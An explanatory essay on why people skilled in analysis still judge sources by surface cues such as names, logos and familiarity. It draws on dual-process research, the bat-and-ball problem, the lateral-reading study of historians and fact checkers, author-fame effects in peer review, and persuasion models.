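# Why people who are good at analysis still judge sources by default heuristics

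## What are credibility heuristics, and what does it mean to fall back on them?

A credibility heuristic is a quick rule for deciding whether to believe a source or a claim based on an easily seen cue, such as a familiar name or a professional-looking page, without examining the evidence. People who examine evidence for a living use such rules too. The relevant research comes from communication researchers, who study how people judge what they read online, and from psychologists, who study errors in reasoning, mostly with puzzles that involve no sources.

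Suppose a statistician on the train home skims an article from an organization called the National Institute for Commuter Health. The article says people who cycle to work take a third fewer sick days. She reads the figure, glances at a tidy chart and moves on, and a week later she repeats the figure to a colleague. She didn't think to ask on the train whether healthy people are simply more likely to cycle, though she would have asked within a minute if she had been reviewing the same claim in a paper.

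In communication research and psychology, credibility means believability. Metzger and Flanagin (2015) explain in *Psychological Approaches to Credibility Assessment Online* that it depends largely on how trustworthy and expert the receiver thinks the source is. Credibility is therefore a perception, which can differ between readers of the same article and is separate from whether the source deserves to be believed.

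The notion of a heuristic owes much to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who argued in *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1973) that people reduce the hard task of estimating a likelihood to a simpler judgement. This generally serves them well but sometimes leads to severe and systematic error. They compared it with judging distance by sharpness. Distant hills usually look blurred, so blur is a fair guide to distance, but on a very clear day a hilltop looks nearer than it is. A walker does not know that she is using this rule, and learning about it does not make the hill look farther away, but she can learn to recognise clear days and allow for them. If the comparison carries over to sources, an official-sounding name will still sound official to the statistician, but she could learn when to discount it.

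In *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman (2002) later described the mechanism as substitution, in which a person who faces a hard question answers an easier one that comes to mind with it and doesn't notice the switch. On the train, the hard question was whether cycling reduces sick days. The easier one was whether the page looked like the work of people who would know, and a glance was enough to answer it.

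Her belief in the figure is a default, a judgement that stands unless something prompts her to examine it. A person can fall back on a heuristic without deciding to trust a source, simply by leaving the default unexamined. Attention is limited, so focusing on one thing leaves less for another, and an article has more features than anyone can weigh. Metzger and Flanagin cite a model of message processing in which people take in a few salient features and pass over the rest. The statistician noticed the name and the chart but not how the institute had chosen its cyclists.

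Most readers seem to rely on credibility heuristics at least some of the time. *Social and Heuristic Approaches to Credibility Evaluation Online* (Metzger, Flanagin and Medders, 2010) reports on focus groups with 109 people, who routinely used heuristics to judge online information. Most also relied on other people's opinions. Metzger and Flanagin also describe a survey of 3,991 American adults, who reported both relying on gut feelings and double-checking facts. Both results depend on what people say about their own habits. The two strategies can also overlap. For example, a reader who looks up a second website, finds that it agrees and stops there has done some checking but has still used a rule of thumb to decide.

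Judging a source differs from judging an argument. The statistician's training helps her judge what a comparison between cyclists and drivers can establish, but it gives her little information about who runs the institute or who pays for it. "The source" can also mean several things. In Metzger and Flanagin's example, a Wikipedia reader might be judging the site, a single entry or the people who wrote it, and might reasonably reach a different verdict on each.

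### Type 1 and Type 2 processing

Psychologists often describe the statistician's two ways of reading, on the train and at her desk, as two types of mental processing. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) define Type 1 processes by their autonomy. These processes run automatically when triggered and make little demand on working memory, the small store in which a person holds and manipulates information. Type 2 processing requires working memory. It also allows a person to keep a supposition separate from a belief, as the statistician would have to do to imagine that the cyclists had been healthier all along.

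Evans and Stanovich treat speed and error as typical correlates of the two types of processing, not as part of their definitions. Type 1 processing tends to be fast and Type 2 slow, and in many experiments the wrong answers come from Type 1 and the right ones from Type 2. But practice can turn a learned rule into a Type 1 process, so an experienced statistician may spot a biased sample at a glance, and deliberate thought can also go wrong. The distinction also doesn't imply two separate systems in the brain, which is one reason both psychologists have dropped the popular labels "System 1" and "System 2".

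In Evans and Stanovich's account, Type 1 processing supplies a default response, and Type 2 processing may or may not intervene. An override occurs when Type 2 processing intervenes and deliberate reasoning replaces the default answer. Some rival theories hold that both types run in parallel from the start.

Other critics doubt that there are two types. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer argue that intuition and deliberation both consist of following rules, so a single kind of process would be enough to explain both. Part of the dispute concerns experiments with syllogisms. In one, participants read that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive, and had to say whether it follows that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but does not follow, and 71 percent accepted it. Only 10 percent accepted an argument of the same form whose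 conclusion was that some millionaires are not rich people.

Evans and Stanovich concede that a conflict between logic and belief does not by itself show two processes. They put more weight on experiments that hurry people or make them hold something else in memory. Under these conditions, logical accuracy falls and belief influences answers more, as we would expect if the added demands disrupted one process but not the other. If they only made the task harder, answers should move towards guessing. This is decent evidence for the distinction, but it comes from syllogisms, and applying it to how people judge an institute's web page is an inference.

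The same line of research distinguishes analytic ability, how well a person reasons when told to, from thinking disposition, how readily they use that ability unprompted. Evans and Stanovich report that people with higher cognitive ability were better at keeping their beliefs from influencing their reasoning only when specifically instructed to reason logically.

Kahneman found something similar among researchers with thorough statistical training. His first joint article with Tversky showed that their casual judgements took strikingly little account of sample size, even though they knew the relevant principles. Kahneman adds that he and Tversky made the same mistake themselves, and that researchers routinely rely on such intuitions when deciding how large a real experiment should be.

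### The bat-and-ball problem

The standard illustration of a default answer and its override is a short puzzle about prices. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents. But then the bat, at a dollar more, would cost $1.10, and the two together $1.20. To solve the problem, call the price of the ball *x*. The bat costs *x* + 1.00, so

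*x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10

2*x* = 0.10

*x* = 0.05

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. Most university students can easily do the algebra, yet Kahneman reports that 47 of 93 students at Princeton and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan got the answer wrong.

Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, combined the puzzle with two others to make the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). If 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100? The correct answer is 5 minutes, and the tempting one is 100. If a patch of lily pads doubles daily and covers a lake in 48 days, when did it cover half? The correct answer is day 47, and the tempting one is day 24. Across 3,428 people, most of them students, the average was 1.24 correct answers out of 3. A third scored zero and 17 percent got all three. Even at the Massachusetts Institute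 of Technology, where scores were highest, slightly more than half missed at least one.

Frederick had good reasons to think that the wrong answer usually comes to mind first. In the margins of the test papers, people had often crossed out 10 cents and written 5, but never the reverse. Those who answered 10 cents also thought the problem was easier. They guessed that 92 percent of people would solve it, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62 percent. People also do far better when no answer comes easily to mind. Suppose a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together, and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. This problem has the same structure as the bat and ball, but few of the people who get the bat and ball wrong would get it wrong.

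Later work casts doubt on Kahneman's conclusion that anyone who writes "10 cents" has simply not checked. In 2023 Andrew Meyer and Frederick published 59 further studies of the problem, some of which scaled the prices up to $110 and $100. Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023), a post on an economics blog, describes two versions. In one, the question came with a suggestion to consider whether the answer could be $5, and most people still answered $10. In the other, people were told that the answer was $5 and asked to enter 5, and 23 percent still got it wrong. Meyer and Frederick sorted their respondents into the "reflective", who solve the problem at once, the "careless", who correct themselves when told that 10 is wrong, and the "hopeless", who cannot or will not find the right answer even then. The blogger, an economist, would have liked a version with money at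 stake, since some respondents may have been joking, but doubted that this explained the results.

A correct answer is also ambiguous, because it may not come from reflection. The cognitive scientist Nick Byrd reports in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* that when people think aloud during tests of this kind, roughly 20 to 80 percent of correct responses come without visible reflection, with the higher rates on the bat-and-ball problem. Some people apparently have no wrong default to override. Meyer and Frederick dispute that this is true of most people who answer correctly.

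It is also unclear how far the cognitive reflection test (CRT) measures willingness to think and how far it measures capacity. If people fail mainly because they avoid the effort, a large working memory should help most when they take their time or have been warned to expect a trap. Rachev, Peycheva and colleagues (2025), in *Does performance on the cognitive reflection test indicate cognitive miserliness?*, tested both predictions. Their first study gave some support to the prediction about slow answers, but a second, confirmatory study did not replicate that result. Neither study supported the prediction about warnings. Working memory capacity predicted scores throughout. We therefore can't attribute a low CRT score to laziness alone, and people with high scores may still not stop to check an article they read on a train.

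### Four explanations of the gap

The statistician's lapse is open to at least four explanations.

She may not have noticed that there was anything to check. Kahneman stresses that people don't notice when they substitute an easier question for the one that matters, so answering the first can feel like answering the second. If so, she lacked sensitivity, which means noticing, without being told, that a situation calls for careful thought.

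Or she may have had a brief doubt and let it go because checking didn't seem worth the effort. Finding out who runs the institute might take ten minutes, and a wrong remark to a colleague does little harm. Metzger and Flanagin describe much online reading this way, as an effort to reach a good enough judgement with limited time and thought. If so, she chose to risk a mistake to save effort, perhaps sensibly.

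Third, she may have lacked a suitable method. Frederick mentions the square root of 19,163 as a problem for which no answer springs to mind. Working out the answer, 138.43, by hand takes a known procedure as well as patience. The psychologist Keith Stanovich calls such learned rules and methods mindware. The statistician has plenty of mindware for biased samples, but may have none for investigating an unfamiliar organisation. One such method is lateral reading, which means leaving the page to check other sources about whoever is behind it.

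Finally, she may have deliberated and followed the cue anyway. She wonders whether the cyclists were healthier to begin with, decides that a national institute would surely have adjusted for that, and ends up more confident than before. Similarly, in a well-known card-selection puzzle, most people choose the cards mentioned in the rule and then, as Evans and Stanovich note, justify the choice by appealing to the logic of the task. Kahneman observes that even when people correct a first impression, they usually correct it too little.

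All four cases look the same to the colleague, who sees a clever person repeat a doubtful figure, but they would respond to different remedies. A well-timed reminder should be enough for someone who didn't notice that the figure needed checking. It will do little for someone who has already decided that checking is not worth ten minutes. She needs a quicker check or a better reason to make one. Someone without a method needs to be taught one. More time to think could make matters worse for someone who reasons her way back to trusting the institute's reputation.

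## Do people trained in analysis judge sources by surface features?

Even when researchers ask skilled people to evaluate a source, many go by its name, its look or its list of references. The best-known evidence comes from a study of historians reading websites. Experiments on peer review, in which scientists assess one another's papers before publication, have found that a famous author's name can sway reviewers too, although the results vary more.

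### Historians, fact checkers and students

*Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017) compared 10 historians, 10 professional fact checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates. The historians all had doctorates and taught at colleges or universities. Wineburg and McGrew chose them because historians evaluate sources for a living and routinely ask who wrote a document and in what circumstances. The fact checkers worked for well-regarded news and fact-checking organisations, and most had no degree beyond a bachelor's. The students were in their first year at Stanford, which rejected 95 percent of applicants.

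Each participant spent about 45 minutes at a laptop, thinking aloud while the researchers recorded the screen. The websites were live, and participants could click on links, open new tabs or search elsewhere. Before each task, the researchers reminded them to do whatever they normally would.

One task was to judge two websites as sources of information about bullying. One belonged to the American Academy of Pediatrics, the world's largest professional organisation of paediatricians, which had 64,000 members at the time. The other belonged to the American College of Pediatricians, a splinter group that broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples and had perhaps 200 to 500 members. The College's article advised schools not to build anti-bullying programmes around any particular group of pupils.

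One fact checker left that article after eight seconds to look up the College. When he came back, he saw that the advice was partly about gay pupils, and said he would never have known this from the article alone.

All ten fact checkers judged the Academy's site more reliable. Five of the historians equivocated. Of the 25 students, 15 chose the College and five chose the Academy.

The historians who judged wrongly were impressed by the College's name and logo, its .org address, its layout and its scientific appearance. The article had an abstract, and its author had a medical degree. Seven of the ten historians commented on the references, and one said they "all seem like perfectly credible sources". Most of the ten references were to refereed journals, but one was to an online dictionary and two were to Yahoo News blogs. Students relied on many of the same features. They also liked the bullet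 points, the lack of advertisements and the amount of information, and one thought that ".org" might mean a government subsidy.

In a second task, participants evaluated a website about the minimum wage that a public relations firm had created without saying so. In a third, they had to find out who had paid the legal costs of nine school students who sued California over teacher tenure.

| | Fact checkers | Historians | Students |
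|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for judging the College's site (out of 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Average score for the minimum-wage site (out of 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Number who found the public relations firm | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 25 |
| Average time to find it, among those who did | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |
| Average score for the legal-costs question (out of 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
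| Average time to answer it | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |

The minimum-wage scores reflect what people worked out on their own in five minutes. Anyone still stuck after that got a hint and three more minutes, so the figures for finding the firm include some people who had help.

Students were quickest to answer the question about legal costs, but they often took the answer from a partisan website and stopped there. The fact checkers spent longer looking over the search results before clicking on anything and were the most likely to confirm the answer elsewhere.

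### Reading down the page and reading across

Wineburg and McGrew call the fact checkers' method lateral reading because the checkers move sideways across browser tabs. Vertical reading means staying on a site and examining it from top to bottom, as one might read a printed document.

The minimum-wage task shows why the difference matters. The article argued that if the United States raised wages as Denmark had, food would cost more and jobs would be scarcer. It linked to *The New York Times*, and the "About" page of the site hosting it described the site as a project of the Employment Policies Institute, a nonprofit organisation that sponsored nonpartisan research. But Berman and Company, a firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, had created both the site and the institute. Neither the site nor the institute's own website disclosed this, so even a very careful reader would have had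 to look elsewhere to discover it.

One fact checker glanced at the article for six seconds before she opened the "About" page and found the institute's name. She opened the institute's website in a new tab, scanned its description of itself and called it "profoundly not helpful". Just over half a minute into the task, she searched for the institute's name. She skipped the first four results and chose an entry on SourceWatch, a reference site, which described the institute as one of several front groups that a public relations firm had set up. The entry quoted a *New York Times* reporter who had visited the institute and seen no evidence that it had an office.

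To check the quotation, she then followed the entry's citation to a National Public Radio story and searched it for the institute's name instead of reading it all. After a little over two minutes, she returned to the original article, which she had barely read, and concluded that the site was promoting an agenda.

A historian also tried to look into the site, about a minute after first seeing it. But she searched for "minimum wage.com", with a space in the name and no extra word such as "funding", and got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating. Adding "conservative?" didn't help. She then went back to the website and opened its research page to see whether the research looked legitimate, which was closer to the work she was used to.

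### Why did the historians do worse?

The participants knew that they were supposed to evaluate the websites, so inattention cannot be the whole explanation. They may have missed that a web page is poor evidence about its own publisher. Wineburg and McGrew suggest that historians and students relied on something like Tversky and Kahneman's representativeness heuristic, in which people judge whether something belongs to a category by how closely it resembles a typical member. The College's site looked much like a typical site for a mainstream medical organisation.

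A missing method explains more. The historian who mistyped the site's name had noticed that its ownership needed checking and tried to check it, but she didn't know how to search well. Another historian, working on the legal-costs question, followed his training and looked for a primary source. He found the original court filing and read it for nearly three minutes. This would have been a sensible way to begin a history of the case, but the filing never mentioned the man who had paid. In terms of the four explanations, both historians had too little mindware for the web, though they had plenty for archives.

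The effort of checking seems a weaker explanation here. On the bullying and minimum-wage tasks, the fact checkers were faster and more accurate, so lateral reading took them less effort than a close reading would have. It would take more effort for someone still learning how to search.

In an interview with Hess (2021), *The Stanford Scholar Bent on Helping Digital Readers Spot Fake News*, Wineburg partly blamed overconfidence, saying that intelligent people "think they can outsmart the web" by looking closely at a page. This may be right, but the study did not measure how confident people were in their ability to judge sources. Fact checkers also had practice and a professional reason to fear mistakes.

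The gap between the fact checkers and the historians was too large to attribute easily to chance, but the groups were tiny and Wineburg and McGrew had selected them deliberately. Wineburg described them as "the opposite of a random sample" in Stanford News' *Stanford scholars observe 'experts' to see how they evaluate the credibility*. Two of the ten historians worked much as the fact checkers did, so a different ten might have produced a noticeably different average. The fact checkers were also younger, with an average age of 34 compared with 47 for the historians.

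Two of the study's tasks used websites whose appearance was misleading, so the study doesn't measure how often readers are wrong to trust a professional look on the web in general. The minimum-wage task also gave people credit for finding out who was behind the site, which is what lateral reading is good for. An economist who stayed on the page and found a serious flaw in its argument about Denmark would have scored zero. The study therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that expertise in judging historical documents does not reliably carry over to identifying who runs a website.

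### The same cues among high-school students

A much larger study found teenagers relying on similar features. For *Students' Civic Online Reasoning*, Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021) gave six tasks and a live internet connection to 3,446 American students who demographically matched high-school students nationally. One task was to investigate a website that promised to "disseminate factual reports" on climate science, and 96 percent of the students never learned that the organisation behind it had ties to the fossil fuel industry. According to *Study*, the News Literacy Project's summary of the results, fewer than 2 percent of answers to this task earned the top rating, "Mastery".

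Students often relied on the site's look, its domain, its "About" page or the amount of information it contained instead of investigating the organisation. In another task, more than half thought that an anonymous Facebook video was strong evidence of voter fraud in the United States. The footage came from Russia, but only three students tracked down the source.

This study suggests where some of the cues come from, though high-school students are not trained analysts, so it can't show what training adds. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Education, Breakstone said of the students that "they did what they’ve been taught to do". Wineburg and McGrew describe the teaching materials he may have had in mind. Many are checklists of ten to thirty questions about a website, such as whether it names an author, gives contact details or has a .org address. Anyone who sets up a misleading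 site can supply all of these. Students who work through such a list are making an effort and following instructions, so laziness doesn't explain every case of relying on surface features.

Looking a source up elsewhere is not enough either. *Measuring what matters*, a study of one biology teacher's ninth-grade students, used a similar task about a climate website with fossil-fuel funding. Before any lessons in lateral reading, only 8 of 109 responses showed an attempt to investigate the source elsewhere. After the lessons many more students tried, but some wrongly concluded that they could trust the organisation because it employed engineers or received money from large companies such as Exxon Mobil. These students knew how to find the relevant facts but didn't understand what the facts implied.

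### Famous names in peer review

Peer reviewers are better placed to judge a source than the historians were. They assess work in their own field, have the whole paper in front of them, and have usually written similar papers. If an author's name still influences them, it probably isn't because they lack a method for judging the paper.

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested this with a real finance paper by two economists at the same institute. Vernon Smith had won the Nobel prize in economics and had about 54,000 citations, while Sabiou Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. Both also helped write up the experiment. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper. In the main comparison, the invitation named no author, and those who accepted received a manuscript that named only Smith, only Inoua or nobody.

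The researchers analysed 313 reports from this comparison. Smith's name helped the paper and Inoua's hurt it, compared with naming no author. Rejection was recommended by 23 percent of reviewers who saw Smith's name, 48 percent who saw no name and 65 percent who saw Inoua's. The shares recommending acceptance or only minor revisions were 59, 24 and 10 percent, respectively.

Other reviewers saw an author's name in the invitation. Of those who replied, 38.5 percent agreed to review the paper when the name was Smith, and 28.5 percent when it was Inoua. Reviewers who accepted an invitation naming Inoua then judged the paper somewhat more favorably than those who learned his name only after accepting an anonymous invitation. The main comparison therefore left names out of the invitations.

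Experience did not seem to protect reviewers, since Huber and colleagues found no sign that those with more citations of their own responded differently to the names on the manuscript. But the experiment used only one paper, in economics, and the contrast in fame between its authors was about as large as that field can offer. Nobody knows how good the paper really was, so the experiment can't show which group of reviewers judged it most accurately.

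Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, studied a wider range of work, the 500 papers under review for a computer science conference. They randomly split the reviewers into a single-blind group, who could see authors' names and affiliations, and a double-blind group, who could not. Nearly every paper had two reviewers from each group.

They then estimated how an author's status changed the odds that a single-blind reviewer would score a paper positively. The odds are the chance of a positive score divided by the chance of a negative one. To allow for differences in quality, the model included the average rating that each paper had received from its double-blind reviewers:

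odds of a positive score = *e*^(*a* + *b* × quality + *c* × status + ...)

Here *status* is 1 if a paper has, for example, an author from a top company and 0 if it doesn't, so having such an author multiplies the odds of a positive score by *e*^*c*. The multiplier was 2.10 for a top company (*c* = 0.74), 1.63 for a famous author, and 1.58 for a top university. If a paper would otherwise have an even chance of a positive score, or odds of 1, an author from a top company would raise the odds to 2.10 and the chance to 2.10/3.10, or 68 percent. A famous author would raise the chance to 62 percent.

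These estimates probably include some real differences in quality. Two double-blind reviewers of the same paper often disagreed, with a correlation of only 0.38 between their ratings, so their average is a rough measure of its quality. If famous authors write better papers on the whole, part of the apparent effect of fame could be quality that the double-blind reviewers missed. Reviewers also bid for the papers they wanted, and those who could see names tended to bid for papers from top universities and companies. Tomkins and colleagues point out that a single-blind reviewer might therefore have chosen a paper for its author and a double-blind reviewer for its topic.

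The wider evidence is mixed. Tomkins and colleagues describe a study in which Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve published papers to the journals that had published them, using invented authors at obscure institutions. Three were recognised, and reviewers rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in method. However, reviewers are so inconsistent that some of those papers might have been rejected under their original names too. A later experiment by Okike and colleagues is more informative. They sent surgical reviewers a fabricated paper that listed two past presidents of a professional academy as its authors. Reviewers who could see the names were significantly more favourable than those who could not.

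The effect of an author's institution is less certain. In Blank's experiment with 1,498 economics papers, authors at middling institutions did better when reviewers knew who they were, but there was no significant difference for authors at the top or bottom ones. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts with different countries and universities attached, and found only weak effects. An eminent person's name may influence reviewers more than a university's. Status may also matter less when people rate a short abstract than when they decide whether to accept a whole paper.

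Reviewers may treat reputation as evidence. They can't repeat every step of an analysis, and someone with Smith's record might seem less likely to have made a careless mistake. A reviewer who reasons this way is using the cue deliberately, and perhaps reasonably. Huber and colleagues favour a different explanation, the halo effect, in which a good impression of one thing spreads to judgements of others. Their experiment can't fully separate the two, but the detailed ratings point towards a halo effect. Reviewers who saw Smith's name gave the paper higher marks on all six of the journal's questions, including whether it was well organised and whether its figures and tables were appropriate. They could see the figures for themselves, so his reputation should have added little to that judgement.

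## Which cues decide what is believed when nobody is checking?

Most readers, unlike peer reviewers, have not agreed to examine what they read closely. They tend to go by whatever is easiest to take in, such as who is making a claim or how familiar it feels. Social psychologists have studied the influence of the speaker since the 1950s, in experiments on persuasion. Evidence on familiarity comes mainly from memory experiments, in which people judge whether trivia statements they have seen before are true.

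### Two models of persuasion

In early persuasion experiments, an expert source sometimes made a message more convincing, sometimes made no difference and occasionally backfired. Around 1980, two theories explained these mixed results in basically the same way, by proposing that the effect of a source depends on how hard the audience is thinking about the message.

Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, distinguished two ways of judging whether a message is valid. People who process it systematically try to understand and weigh its arguments. People who process it heuristically apply a simple rule, for example that experts can usually be trusted, and may hardly take in the arguments. In her first experiment, students read an interview in which a university administrator either praised or insulted undergraduates, then gave two or six arguments for a proposal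 such as switching to a three-term year. Students who expected to discuss that proposal later were more persuaded by six arguments than by two, regardless of whether they had reason to like him. Students who expected to discuss a different topic went by his likability and ignored the number of arguments.

Chaiken's theory became known as the heuristic-systematic model. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015), in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, set out two principles behind it. Under the least effort principle, people prefer the easier kind of processing if all else is equal. Under the sufficiency principle, they also want a certain level of confidence in their judgement and will work harder to reach it. The amount of work depends on the difference between the two levels:

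confidence gap = desired confidence − actual confidence

A reader first uses a heuristic to close the gap between the confidence she has and the confidence she wants. If the heuristic isn't enough, she turns to the arguments, provided that she has the time and knowledge to do so. Her employer could therefore make the statistician on the train read more carefully by asking her to present the sick-leave figure to the board, which would raise the confidence she wants. A colleague could have the same effect by remarking that he has never heard of the institute, which would lower the confidence she has. Maheswaran and Chaiken found that even people with little at stake processed a message systematically when the cue conflicted with the content.

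In this model, analytical skill lets people process information systematically but doesn't make them do so. A respected name can make even a very able reader as confident as she wants to be before she reads the first argument.

In the other theory, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, people can be persuaded by thinking about the arguments (the "central route") or by cues such as the source's expertise or attractiveness (the "peripheral route"). Petty and Cacioppo call thinking about the arguments "elaboration", and its likelihood depends on motivation and ability, much as in Chaiken's model. The two theories differ mainly over how the routes combine. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) explain in *Persuasion by a Single Route* that Petty and Cacioppo describe a trade-off in which cues matter less as people think more about the arguments. Chaiken allows both kinds of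 processing to operate fully at once, so that they can reinforce each other or conflict.

### The proposed exam

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, saw a weakness in Chaiken's experiment. A student who had not thought about any of the arguments could still notice that there were six, and might take the number as a cue. So Petty and his colleagues kept the number of arguments constant and varied their quality.

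They told 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri that the chancellor was seeking recommendations for changes in university policy, and asked them to help rate some recorded policy statements for broadcast quality. Each student heard a recording, always by the same speaker, proposing that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before they could graduate. Petty and colleagues varied three things independently:

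- **Personal relevance.** Half the students read that the changes would begin the following year, and half that they would begin in ten years.
- **Source.** Half learned that the recording was based on a report by a class at a local high school. The others learned that it came from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor.
- **Arguments.** Both versions had eight arguments and were equally long. The strong version relied on statistics and other data, such as a recovery in test scores at universities that had introduced the exam. The weak version relied more on opinion and anecdote, including a friend of the author who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

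The students then gave their own views on the exam. In the table, higher scores are more favourable, and zero is the average. A separate group who heard no recording scored −0.18.

| Arguments and source | Exam could begin next year | Exam could begin in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments, expert source | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong arguments, non-expert source | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak arguments, expert source | −0.38 | 0.25 |
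| Weak arguments, non-expert source | −0.58 | −0.64 |

The effect of argument strength is the average of the two strong-argument scores minus the average of the two weak-argument scores. For students who might have to take the exam, this is

(0.64 + 0.61)/2 − (−0.38 − 0.58)/2 = 1.11

The same calculation for the source gives an effect of only 0.12. For students who would be long gone, the source had the larger effect, at 0.71 compared with 0.34 for the arguments. Relevance interacted statistically with both of the other factors. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, found the same pattern with magazine advertisements, where famous athletes as endorsers made more difference to people with little stake in the product.

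Since every student had the same chance of being in either group, differences in ability can't explain the pattern. Students who relied on the source were presumably just as able to tell a statistic from an anecdote, but had less reason to make the effort. This fits the explanation that people don't check when it seems like more effort than it is worth.

The results are less clear than textbook summaries suggest. The interaction between relevance and source only just reached statistical significance. An expert source also didn't raise support significantly above the level among students who heard no recording, so part of the apparent effect of expertise may have come from students dismissing a high-school class as a source.

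The arguments also affected how students saw the source. On an 11-point scale, they rated the speaker's qualifications at 6.8 when he represented the Carnegie Commission and 5.7 when he represented the high-school class. Argument quality made a much larger difference, with ratings of 7.6 after strong arguments and 4.9 after weak ones. *On the Interplay between Heuristic and Systematic Processes in Persuasion* suggests that people may judge a source's expertise by the quality of the arguments and then trust the expert, which would fit these ratings. In another study it describes, perceived expertise accounted for part of the effect of argument quality. If the same happened here, some of the students who seemed to be weighing the proposal may have been judging the speaker.

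### When careful thought follows the cue

Making people care about a judgement doesn't always stop the source from influencing them. The best evidence is in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994), Chaiken and Durairaj Maheswaran's experiment with a fictitious answering machine, the XT-100.

Some participants believed that their opinions would count heavily in a decision about a machine that would be sold in their area. Others believed that they were part of a large survey, that individual opinions hardly mattered and that the machine would be sold elsewhere. All of them read a favourable description of the machine, from either *Consumer Reports*, a respected magazine that tests products, or a promotional pamphlet by Kmart, a discount chain. The arguments in the description were strong, weak or an ambiguous mixture.

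Participants with little at stake liked the machine better if the description came from *Consumer Reports*, whatever it said. For those with more at stake, only the arguments counted when they were clear and contradicted the source cue, as when *Consumer Reports* gave weak ones. When clear arguments agreed with the cue, both had an effect.

When the description was ambiguous, participants with more at stake did think about the product, but the source influenced what they thought. Those who believed they were reading *Consumer Reports* had more favourable thoughts about the same mixed evidence, and these thoughts affected their opinion of the machine. The source also influenced their opinion directly. *The role of mood and message ambiguity* (1994) reports a similar bias in a preliminary experiment, where a credible source influenced the thoughts of students in a sad mood when the arguments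 were ambiguous.

This is a clear case of deliberating and still following the cue. It may also be common outside the laboratory, where evidence is often mixed. A reader who thinks carefully about an ambiguous report from a respected organisation might sincerely feel that she has judged it on its merits, so telling her to think harder might not help.

Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe a related experiment by Darke and colleagues that bears on statistical training. Students learned that 80 percent of their fellow students supported, or opposed, a comprehensive exam, according to a poll of either 10 students or 1,000. Students who would not be affected by the exam followed the majority regardless of the poll's size. Those who might be affected gave more weight to the larger poll, as they should have, but the majority still influenced them, and they came up with thoughts that favoured its side.

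What people want to believe can also determine which heuristic they use. In Chaiken and Ledgerwood's example, someone defending a cherished position may decide that experts know best when an expert agrees with her, and that outsiders can't be trusted when one disagrees. People usually don't notice that they are being selective, and knowing a lot about a subject doesn't prevent it. *Biased Systematic Processing* (2016) cites studies in which politically sophisticated citizens looked for evidence that confirmed their views and were critical of arguments against them.

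### Do people rely on the source, or on whatever is easy?

Kruglanski and Thompson argue that these experiments confused the type of information, cue or argument, with how easy it was to process. In 13 prominent studies of the two models, the cue was always easier to process than the arguments. It came before them in nine of the studies and at the same time in the other four. Students with no stake in an exam might therefore have relied on the Carnegie Commission's name because it was short and came first, and a short, simple argument might have worked just as well.

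To test this, Kruglanski and Thompson made the information about the source laborious to read. Students at the University of Maryland read a one-page résumé of a Mr Whittaker, then his letter recommending a comprehensive exam. The letter was the same for everyone, but one version of the résumé described a career in university curriculum studies and the other described a career in physical education for young children.

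The source's expertise had no reliable effect on students who thought the proposed exam would come only to distant universities. Students who thought it might come to their own university rated the proposal at 0.22 on a scale from −4 to 4 when the source was an expert, and at −0.95 when he was not. In a second experiment, all the students had a stake in the exam, but half had to remember a nine-digit number while they read. The source's expertise affected only those who did not have to remember a number.

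The results are consistent with Chaiken's model, which predicts that a source will influence motivated readers when the evidence is mixed, as it was in the letter, where most of the arguments were moderately weak and two were strong. But the experiments also show that a person can use information about a source in a way that takes effort and thought. The fact checkers did this when they opened new tabs to investigate an unfamiliar institute, though they might look like lazy readers under the persuasion models because they paid little attention to the article's arguments.

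In the persuasion experiments, researchers told participants who the source was, and participants had no reason to wonder whether the Carnegie Commission was what it appeared to be. But someone reading a web page has to work that out for herself, and the cues she uses may come from the organisation she is judging.

### Six heuristics for judging websites

The focus groups in *Social and Heuristic Approaches to Credibility Evaluation Online* produced a list of the rules people use when nobody is checking. Metzger and Flanagin define six, which the table illustrates with everyday examples.

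| Heuristic | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Prefer a source whose name you recognise | Choosing a famous hospital's page on back pain over an unfamiliar clinic's |
| Endorsement | Believe what other people believe or recommend | Trusting a site because a friend uses it or because thousands have rated it highly |
| Consistency | Believe a claim when another source agrees | Finding the same figure on a second website and looking no further |
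| Self-confirmation | Believe what fits your existing opinions | Accepting, as a keen cyclist, that cyclists take fewer sick days |
| Expectancy violation | Distrust a site that isn't as you expected | Leaving a page that has spelling mistakes or asks for needless personal details |
| Persuasive intent | Distrust anything that seems to be selling something | Dismissing an article because of an unexpected advertisement beside it |

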